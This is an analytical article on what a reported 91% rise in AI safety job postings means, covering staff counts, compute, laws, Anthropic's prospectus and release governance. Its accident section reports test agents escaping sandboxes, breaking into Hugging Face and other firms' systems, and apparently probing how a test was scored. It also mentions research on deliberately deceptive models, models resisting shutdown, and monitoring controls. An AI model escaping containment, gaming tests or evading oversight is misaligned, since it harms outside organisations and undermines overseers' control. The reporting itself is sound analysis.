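Research on a wider group of employers suggests that these jobs typically concern everyday harms. The AI Workforce Consortium, a research group led by the networking company Cisco, examined 50 information technology jobs across rich countries. Specialists in AI risk and governance were the fastest-growing group, growing faster even than AI programmers, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. These specialists typically make sure that AI agents do not leak data or crash a company's operations.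 Banks and hospitals that use AI need such people, and there are many more banks and hospitals than frontier developers. If LinkedIn's category includes these specialists, they could account for most of its growth even if OpenAI and Anthropic had hired nobody.

Some AI safety jobs concern catastrophic risk, including jobs at OpenAI on self-improving AI and at Anthropic on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. But there is no published estimate of their share of all AI safety vacancies, and without that share it is unclear what the 91% means.

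### How a rise of 91% could hide a rise of 10%

Suppose employers advertised 1,000 AI safety jobs in one year, 100 of which concerned catastrophic risk. If the total rose 91% the next year, to 1,910, the number of catastrophic-risk jobs would depend on how much the number of other safety jobs grew from 900.

| Growth of the other 900 posts | Other posts, second year | Catastrophe posts, second year | Change in catastrophe posts |
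|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 1,010 | +910% |
| 50% | 1,350 | 560 | +460% |
| 91% | 1,719 | 191 | +91% |
| 100% | 1,800 | 110 | +10% |
| 105% | 1,845 | 65 | −35% |

If the everyday posts doubled, the catastrophe posts would rise from 100 to 110, and their share of the total would fall from 10% to 5.8%. If the everyday posts grew slightly faster than that, the number of catastrophe posts would fall while the headline figure stayed the same. At the other extreme, catastrophe posts could have increased tenfold.

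The result is so sensitive because catastrophe posts start as a small part of the total. If they had been 500 of the original 1,000, and the other 500 had doubled, catastrophe posts would have risen by 82%, to 910 of the 1,910. Anyone who takes the 91% as a sign of growing fear therefore has to assume either that catastrophe was already a large part of the category or that the two kinds of job grew at similar rates. Either could be true, but no published evidence supports them.

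A rise in advertisements is also different from a rise in staff. A company with 200 safety staff might advertise 40 new posts in one year and 76 in the next, a 90% rise in advertisements. If it filled every post and nobody left, its staff would grow by 20% in the first year, to 240, and by 32% in the second, to 316. Departures would reduce this growth.

Vacancies miss some hiring as well. Employers often don't publicly advertise jobs for people with many years of experience, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Vacancy counts also leave out transfers, such as Anthropic's move of about 150 engineers. The same 2025 article noted fewer safety-related job postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, so a combined total can hide opposite changes even among the leading developers.

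### Counting people instead of advertisements

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE. In September 2025, he estimated about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

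He found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and listed each one with the year it began. He then estimated their safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and he describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. The 2025 version covered 70 technical organisations and 45 others. His definition focuses much more on catastrophic risk than LinkedIn's appears to, though it includes work on jailbreaks and the reliability of language models, which is also relevant to everyday harms.

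Growth between two counts works out as

(later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.

The whole field grew by (1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1, or about 40% a year. Yet the curve McAleese fitted to his technical data rises by only 21% a year. The table lists these rates with three others that follow from his data.

| What the rate covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Whole field, from his 2022 count to his 2025 count | 40% |
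| Non-technical staff, from 2022 count to 2025 count | 71% |
| Technical staff, from 2022 count to 2025 count | 26% |
| Technical staff, curve fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Technical staff, 2025 list used for both years | about 15% |

Most of the gap between 40% and 21% comes from policy and advocacy, which the 21% excludes. The fitted curve also covers 15 years, including a slow decade before 2020. It makes growth look slower than it was because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it began. For example, his data lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company was new and certainly had far fewer. Commenters pointed this out, and he agreed that his early figures were too high.

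The comparison between the two counts, however, overstates growth, because McAleese knew of more organisations in 2025 than in 2022 and some of those he added already existed in 2022. The organisations on his 2025 list that were active in 2022 add up to about 400 technical FTEs for that year, compared with his original estimate of 300. Growth from 400 is only about 15% a year, though this calculation leaves out any expansion within organisations that already existed in 2022. Technical staff probably grew by between 15% and 26% a year, which is fast for a research field but slow for an AI company.

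Other researchers thought the totals were too low. One objected that McAleese was counting people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who do the same work under another name. Chinese institutes were largely absent from the list. It included 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre, but a member of the centre put its technical staff nearer 18. Another reader noticed that the new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that those revisions were partly due to his assumption that headcounts stayed constant.

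Other errors inflated the count. He listed one organisation twice. He also counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerns the risks of very powerful AI. An undercount still seems more likely overall, because it is easier to miss a research group than to include one that doesn't exist.

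A bigger limitation for explaining why companies are hiring is that few of the people counted work at companies. The 2025 list includes 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These 110 people make up about a tenth of the field. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies employ nearly all the rest, so the field could have doubled while the companies hired hardly anyone. The count also stops in September 2025, almost exactly when the year covered by LinkedIn's 91% figure begins.

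### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Numbers for the companies themselves come from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that spending on safety jobs looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mint also published the column, under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

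The leading developers had refused to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

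Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even outsiders who take part in bug bounties. It also counted people working on security and on users' mental health. The number working on catastrophic risk must therefore be lower than 373, unless the search missed a great many people. It may have, because researchers at these companies often keep their public profiles vague.

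Of the 373, Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, about three times the 40 in McAleese's list six months earlier. Some of the difference must come from growth, but most of it probably comes from McAleese's narrower definition, which included only teams working full-time on technical safety research. If that definition roughly captures work on catastrophic risk, perhaps a third of the people Glass.ai found at Anthropic were doing such work. This is a loose estimate because both counts are guesses from public information, and McAleese's left out people who test models for weapons risks or guard the models.

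The companies' total staff is also uncertain, which makes any percentage less reliable than it looks. Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*, an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, gives about 4,500 for OpenAI and 1,500 for Anthropic. These three figures add up to 10,000, which would leave about 1,000 of Olson's total for xAI, so that total probably includes a similar figure for Anthropic.

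Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 implies that this figure was much too low. According to Mint, the company reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, and $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on a year earlier. The same nine months of 2025 must then have brought in about $2.5 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives nearly $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion for its last quarter. Revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was therefore about $35 billion, and

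$35 billion ÷ $6.6 million ≈ 5,300 employees.

If Anthropic used its average headcount for the year, that average is centered on the end of March 2026, within two weeks of Olson's column. Safety staff would then have been 119 of 5,300, or 2.2%, compared with 7.9% of a workforce of 1,500. If Anthropic used its headcount at the end of September, the March share would be between those two percentages. Using 5,300 in the total for all four companies lowers the combined share from 3.4% to about 2.5%.

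The prospectus also gives revenue per employee for the year before as $1.4 million. The same calculation produces a staff of roughly 1,800 to 2,100, so Anthropic grew to between two and a half and three times its earlier size in a year. Its safety staff would have had to grow by at least 150% to keep their share. OpenAI was planning to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish, and would need 78% more safety staff to keep their share. A 91% increase in safety staff would therefore mean a slightly larger share of staff at OpenAI and a much smaller one at Anthropic, though it would be a remarkable commitment at a company whose size was steady.

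The 91% figure covers vacancies at all kinds of employer, so it cannot show that the share fell at Anthropic. But it doesn't support the idea that the share rose, and people who quote it as evidence of alarm usually leave out how fast the rest of these companies grew. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, growing nearly 80% a year. That is several times faster than the growth McAleese estimates for technical safety staff over a similar period.

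### The companies' reply

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. xAI did not respond. Anthropic gave the most specific answer, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company.

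This reply has considerable merit. The engineers who train a model also train it to refuse dangerous requests, and a security engineer who protects the model file may have no safety title. If 1,000 Anthropic engineers each spent a tenth of their time on such work, they would add 100 full-time equivalents and nearly double Glass.ai's figure. Counting the 150 transferred engineers would more than double it, although much of their work has little to do with catastrophe.

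This argument has no clear limit, because almost anyone who fixes a bug makes a product safer in some sense, and a company that counted this way could report any share it liked. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on safety is also easier to redirect before a deadline than someone who works on it full time. The companies could answer both points by publishing their own estimate and defining what it counts, but so far they have instead disputed Olson's estimate.

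Small teams can also do important work. Olson mentions that about a dozen of DeepMind's 4,000 people did most of the research on protein folding that won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, and that one person wrote most of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. She offers these as examples of modest efforts that bring a company a lot of good publicity. They are equally good evidence that headcount is a poor measure of results. A safety method, once found, takes little work to copy into every later model. That is one reason to be wary of comparisons with fields like green energy, where Britain had 690,900 full-time equivalent jobs in 2023, according to official statistics, many of them involving work that has to be repeated at every site.

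Testing depends more directly on the number of staff. A chemist can review only so many transcripts in a week, so if the company releases models more often, it must either assign more chemists to review them or give each model less attention. A low share of staff is therefore more worrying for evaluations and enforcement than for basic research.

### Computing power

Headcount leaves out computing, which is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, it spends about $3.4 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, several times the highest salary in its safety job advertisements. Much of this computing serves customers, and safety teams have to compete with other researchers for the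 rest.

How a company divides its computing power affects what its safety researchers can do, and a headcount doesn't show this. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 research staff, 50 of them in safety. In the first, the safety researchers get 1% of the computing power set aside for research, which limits them to small models and short experiments. In the second, they get 15% and can retrain a large model to see whether a fix survives. Companies can state this share publicly, as OpenAI did when it promised a fifth of its computing power to one safety team.

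Computing will matter more if AI agents take over part of the research. Agents like those that Chen and colleagues tested are cheap enough for a company to double its safety experiments without hiring anyone. A company might also cut safety staff and claim that agents had replaced them. In both cases, the number of safety staff would become a worse measure of how much safety work the company does.

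However, computing power used for safety is also hard to define, because accountants could count the cost of training on human judgements as either safety or product development. A narrow measure would be easier to check, for example the computing used by teams whose main task is to find or reduce catastrophic risk, plus the computing used for dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Figures that would answer the question

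LinkedIn could clear up most of the confusion about vacancies by publishing the number of posts in each year, the job titles and duties it included, and separate figures for frontier developers and other employers. The separate figures would show whether the 91% came mainly from companies that build the most capable models or from companies that use them.

The developers would need to publish more data, most usefully the number of FTEs in safety work for each of the past three years, with catastrophic risk separate from everyday harms and total staff alongside. They should also list new hires, transfers and departures separately, so that a company could not report growth by renaming a team. They should report the share of research computing that safety teams actually used, since a product launch can take computing that was allocated to safety. A rising share of both staff and computing for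 catastrophic risk would be evidence for the fear explanation. The business explanation would be much more plausible if everyday safety staff grew as fast as the number of customers while the catastrophe teams stayed the same size.

Anthropic had a chance to publish such numbers in its prospectus, because a company that sells shares has to explain its costs to investors. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic instead played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. A company trying to reassure investors has some reason to do that even if it spends heavily on safety.

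Outsiders could do part of this work without anyone's permission. Developers' job advertisements are public while they are open, so a researcher could save them each year and sort them by the kind of harm their duties address. The sample would have to be fairly large. A fall in the catastrophe share from 10% to 5.8%, as in the example above, could easily be chance with 200 posts from each year, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

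## Accidents, laws and customers as reasons for hiring

LinkedIn's 91% figure covers roughly the 12 months to September 2026. In that period, AI companies' agents broke into real organisations' computers, a Californian law on the most capable models took effect, and the companies gained many more business customers. The dates of these events help to show which of them could have prompted the hiring.

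### Models that entered real systems

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. They reached its working servers and took some private data, according to *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that they were looking for answers to a test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

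Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own before the end of July and a fourth in September. According to the company's account, summarised by The Indian Express (2026), four of its models entered outsiders' systems during exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours. One early model gained administrator privileges, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and found no evidence that the models had coordinated or deliberately evaded oversight.

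During a test, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Glavcom reports that the test had an internet connection by mistake, and that the made-up company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Meta has also disclosed that models under test entered real companies' systems.

Preventing accidents like these requires different kinds of staff. A careful engineer could have prevented Google's accident by checking the connection and the name. OpenAI's is harder to fix because the agents went after a target that nobody had given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines gaps in the company's safeguards, misalignment in training, reward hacking, and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop. Closing the gaps in the safeguards is work for security engineers, and the other problems are largely work for alignment researchers.

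### What the companies did afterwards

Glavcom gives the accidents as one reason for the 91% rise, but they are unlikely to be the main one. If employers advertised 100 AI safety jobs a month in the first year, or 1,200 in all, a 91% rise would mean 2,292 in the second. If they had kept advertising 100 a month until mid-July, they would have had to advertise the other 1,342 in the last two and a half months. That would have required a sudden jump to about 537 a month, more than five times the earlier rate. The accidents could explain the whole rise only if LinkedIn compared a short period, such as one September with the next.

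The new jobs most visibly linked to the attack were in communications. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* found several openings at OpenAI in August for people to explain its safety work to the public. One advertisement, since removed, was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", who would decide which technical details mattered and help outsiders understand both the protections and "the uncertainties that remain". However, the connection with Hugging Face was Marketing Brew's, and Anthropic had advertised a job promoting "safe AI" to business customers earlier in the year. Still, the reassurance explanation predicts jobs like these. They don't involve making models safer, though LinkedIn may count them as AI safety jobs.

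Much of OpenAI's security response needed few new people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems now sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them. They also search the company's network for weaknesses and check changes to its code, while people still make the high-impact decisions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses, including every internal use that involved tools. Monitoring on that scale produces far more alarms, so it may create work for analysts even if software handles most of them. Anthropic met part of its own need by transferring engineers from product teams, and a count of vacancies would not include these transfers.

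In August, however, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that senior staff in separate teams took over subjects such as biology and hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. OpenAI was still advertising a research post on that team in August, which slightly supports its denial, although companies are often slow to remove old advertisements. If the *Financial Times* was right, the specialists may have kept doing the same work under other managers, but a company acting mainly out of fear would have had little reason to break up its catastrophic risk team that month.

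### What the laws require, and of whom

Laws create steadier demand for safety staff because companies must meet their legal duties again for every model and incident. Three of the four most relevant laws have clear starting dates.

| Law | Start | Main duties | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | test the most capable models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | evaluators, red teamers, security engineers |
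| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk, report critical incidents within 15 days | evaluators, policy specialists, investigators |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | the same, with investigators available at short notice |

Risk assessment needs the most specialised people. European rules require developers to run adversarial tests on any model with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. California also requires regular summaries of the dangers from a company's internal use of its own models. It counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Companies need the same chemists, virologists and hacking experts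 to assess these risks as they would to assess the risk of extinction.

Incident reporting requires investigators who can reconstruct what an agent did and lawyers who can decide whether it meets the legal definition. That decision may be difficult. Most kinds of critical incident in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. Another kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It isn't clear whether the July attack qualifies, since nobody was hurt and the agents were in a test. A company has 15 days to decide in California and will have three in New York, which leaves little time to recruit these specialists after an incident.

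Illinois' SB 315, the newest of the four, adds a requirement for an independent audit. Someone at the company has to record which tests the staff ran, who approved the results and whether the company followed its framework, so that the auditor can check them. Audits also create jobs at the auditors, who need people who understand frontier models. Most people with that experience work for the companies being audited.

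None of these laws sets a minimum number of safety staff, and the penalties vary greatly. A violation in California costs at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, so the maximum fine rises as the company grows. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, the maximum is about $138 million. A fine imposed in 2027 could exceed $990 million, because Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

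Laws also tend to copy what companies already do. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the United States still had no binding rules on frontier AI, so companies could change such promises as they liked. Anthropic had originally promised to define its ASL-4 level in full before it had an ASL-3 model. It revised that promise before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated. California now requires a large developer to publish and explain any important change to its framework within 30 days, so a company that still chooses to weaken a promise needs staff who can defend the change in public.

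So the laws cannot be why companies created the first evaluation teams. They probably make the teams harder to cut, since a company that dismissed its evaluators would soon have trouble meeting its legal duties. They also do little to explain why a bank or hospital would hire safety staff, because the duties above fall on developers of powerful models, not their customers.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Companies that keep to it will need auditors and staff to prepare for audits. The press reported LinkedIn's figure a day after the signing, so the accord can affect only later hiring.

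### What customers pay for

The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the 12 months to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. That is about a twelvefold increase, compared with less than a doubling in AI safety vacancies across all employers. If each large customer needed even a little extra security or compliance work, this growth alone could account for many new posts.

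Anthropic has argued for years that these customers want safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. The Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News, describes safety as part of how the company tries to win business customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that responsible products sell. His claim is plausible for reliability, but less so for protections that only get in the customer's way.

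Competition may weaken the limits on what AI models will answer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University notes that American models have become more cautious about dangerous questions. She asks whether their makers will rethink some of those limits as they compete with Chinese models that answer more freely. Customers who want fewer refusals give a company a reason to hire people to make its filters more precise, but not stricter.

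Anthropic's income from rule-breakers shows how safety work and sales can conflict. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. An analyst who finds such a customer sooner costs the company income, at least in the short run. But Mint suggests that these customers probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Banning a rival protects Anthropic's business, so this enforcement is weak evidence that fear drives its safety hiring.

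### What investors can do

Investors were also a concern well before the July attack. By December 2025, Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm to prepare for a share sale. On 1 June 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026), and it filed the public version on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

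Anthropic's public shareholders will have little direct say over safety hiring, because its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors can still refuse to buy, sell when something goes wrong, or sue. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more freedom and access. He expects it to hurt shareholders through lawsuits and tighter regulation. A company that wanted to satisfy him would hire for security, testing and legal compliance, whatever it believed about the risk of human extinction.

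Gaps in insurance strengthen the financial case for hiring safety staff. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A fully insured company can leave part of the cost of an accident to its insurer. Without full insurance, shareholders bear the loss up to the value of the company, so the safety team is worth more to them.

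Regulators add to the pressure to hire. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. Anthropic needs people to find the records and answer the questions, though the demand came too late to affect the 91% figure.

### Why a prospectus contains warnings of catastrophe

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In the first, the company says its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave," in unintended or misaligned ways. It also warns of models that resist being shut down, and of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, which owns xAI, described its risks in 38 pages when it sold shares in June.

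Securities law explains much of why companies list so many risks in a prospectus. American rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky. If the prospectus contains a serious false statement or leaves out something important, buyers who lose money can sue, and under the Securities Act of 1933 they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An unnecessary warning does the company little harm by comparison, since investors expect a long list. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common.

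Anthropic had particular reasons to mention catastrophe in its prospectus. Amodei had already warned in a public essay that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. If the prospectus had ignored that danger and an accident had then caused the share price to collapse, a lawyer could have cited the essay in court. The past tense in the first risk factor also has a legal use, because American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had happened. By October, Anthropic's models had already entered other organisations' systems.

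The State of AI, a little-known website, draws the opposite conclusion from the same law. It argues that Anthropic used to risk little by warning about extinction, and that the warnings helped its brand, whereas in a prospectus managers state what they believe could go wrong under threat of liability. This is a fair point about invented dangers, since a careful lawyer would strike them out. But an executive could sign a statement that extinction "could" happen whether they put the chance at one in 10,000 or one in four.

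Invented numbers make the weakness of the evidence clearer. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders do or do not fear a catastrophe. Leaders who fear one would include the warning 99% of the time, and leaders who don't would include it 90% of the time on their lawyers' advice. After reading the warning, the observer should put the chance that they are afraid at

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%,

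up from 50%. The warning would tell the observer much more if unworried leaders usually left it out. Reuters, quoted by Hindustan Times, found that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, so there are hardly any earlier cases from which to estimate the 90%.

Readers disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of AI in its prospectus. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical columnist finds the company's effort to warn investors remarkable. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot". He notes that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes a passage that fits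 his description. According to the passage, concerns about catastrophe have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others. This wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic's leaders share those concerns.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because Amodei's September essay is far more alarming than anything quoted from the prospectus. If the leaders mean what they write elsewhere, the share sale has made them more restrained. This is evidence against the idea that they invented the danger to attract money, at least from these investors.

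A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, but gave no spending figure, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic said separately that month that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing during a sample week in July. Figures like this could test the three explanations, but one week cannot show whether the share is rising. That week may also not have been typical, because it was in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

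### Which came first

Some of the work clearly predates all these pressures. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a meeting its reporter observed in July 2023, where Anthropic's alignment team planned a version of Claude that would deliberately lie to its users, so that researchers could learn whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Anthropic had only just opened Claude to the general public, and the project could not have been a response to customer requests.

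| Team or post | Date | Pressures already present |
|---|---|---|
| First safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | around 2016 | none of the three |
| Anthropic's work on deceptive models | July 2023 | few customers, no law on frontier AI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | October 2023 | many customers, no law in force |
| OpenAI's advertisement for a misalignment researcher | June 2026 | large customers, European and Californian law |
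| OpenAI's safety communications posts | August 2026 | all three |

The June advertisement appeared about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI evidently took the danger seriously before it was widely reported. But the company was also already selling agents to businesses, which gave it a commercial reason to study the same failure.

A fearful company and a merely prudent one would often hire at the same time, since both respond to better models and to accidents. Both also act in advance. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect, and a sensible company would have used those months to recruit. Hiring that came before a law took effect can therefore still be due to the law. Dates alone can also make hiring look like a response to an accident when the fear came earlier. A frightened research director may have asked for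 more staff for years and won the budget only after an accident persuaded the finance department.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, so it had little time to hire in response before the public knew. The companies' internal requests for staff would be more useful than their job advertisements, because they would show when managers first asked for each post and what reason they gave.

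## Whether safety staff can delay or stop a model

A company can hire an evaluator early enough and still ignore her findings. Suppose a chemist concludes that a new model gives amateurs too much help with a nerve agent. If her job is only to advise, an executive may release the model the same day she reports this. If the company requires her approval, the release waits until she agrees or someone more senior overrules her. If she has a veto, nobody in the company can overrule her. Few employees in any industry have a lasting veto, because whoever appointed them can usually replace them.

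### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, safety staff advise on whether to release a model, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, sets out the procedure. Staff report their test results in one document and describe the planned protections in another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger protections. The decision-maker may accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" by withholding its view. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who often recommended delay might not be reappointed.

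Directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee, whose role the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, the committee can require protections, including a halt to a release. When directors decide on safety, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper this is close to a veto, but directors hold it, not staff. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff to check what the company tells them. In September the chair, Zico Kolter, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's.

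OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second set of rules, written in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law. It refers readers to the older document for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so it gives safety staff no extra power.

Anthropic gave one safety post more formal authority. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its protections were adequate, which amounts to a sign-off. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. His position as a founder makes him harder to ignore than an analyst, but it also gives him more to lose from a delay.

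A board sits above them. The Indian Express reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the board's members, to protect Anthropic's mission when it conflicts with shareholders' interests. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no special focus on AI safety.

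At Google DeepMind, a committee has to approve each model. Google (2026) calls it the Launch Review forum and mentions a separate council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that considers very advanced AI. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, the company may not deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves its safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain thresholds.

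The power this gives safety staff depends on who sits on the committee. If most of the members run products, the safety staff are still advisers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 rules, finds the new governance section thin and the whole system dependent on internal judgement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | staff who test the model and assess its risks | staff who write the safety case |
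| Who decides | chief executive or his delegate | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule | the board and its safety committee | the board | presumably the leaders of Google and Alphabet |

Staff have more power over a single experiment than over a release. According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), an alarm pages the safety, security and research teams when monitors find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that by November the company also had a "control room" that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

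In these emergencies, doubt is a reason to stop, but OpenAI's chief executive can release a model after hearing the same doubt.

### The team that was promised a fifth of the computing power

Safety staff also need resources before they can make recommendations. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

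The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what OpenAI had secured at the time. If OpenAI later had ten times as much, that amount would be 2% of the total. The promise was also hard to check, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the allocation over the four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike explained his reasons on X, in posts quoted in a news report that Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES* reproduces. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time" and wanted it to devote much more of its capacity to security, monitoring, preparedness and safety. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power for its research.

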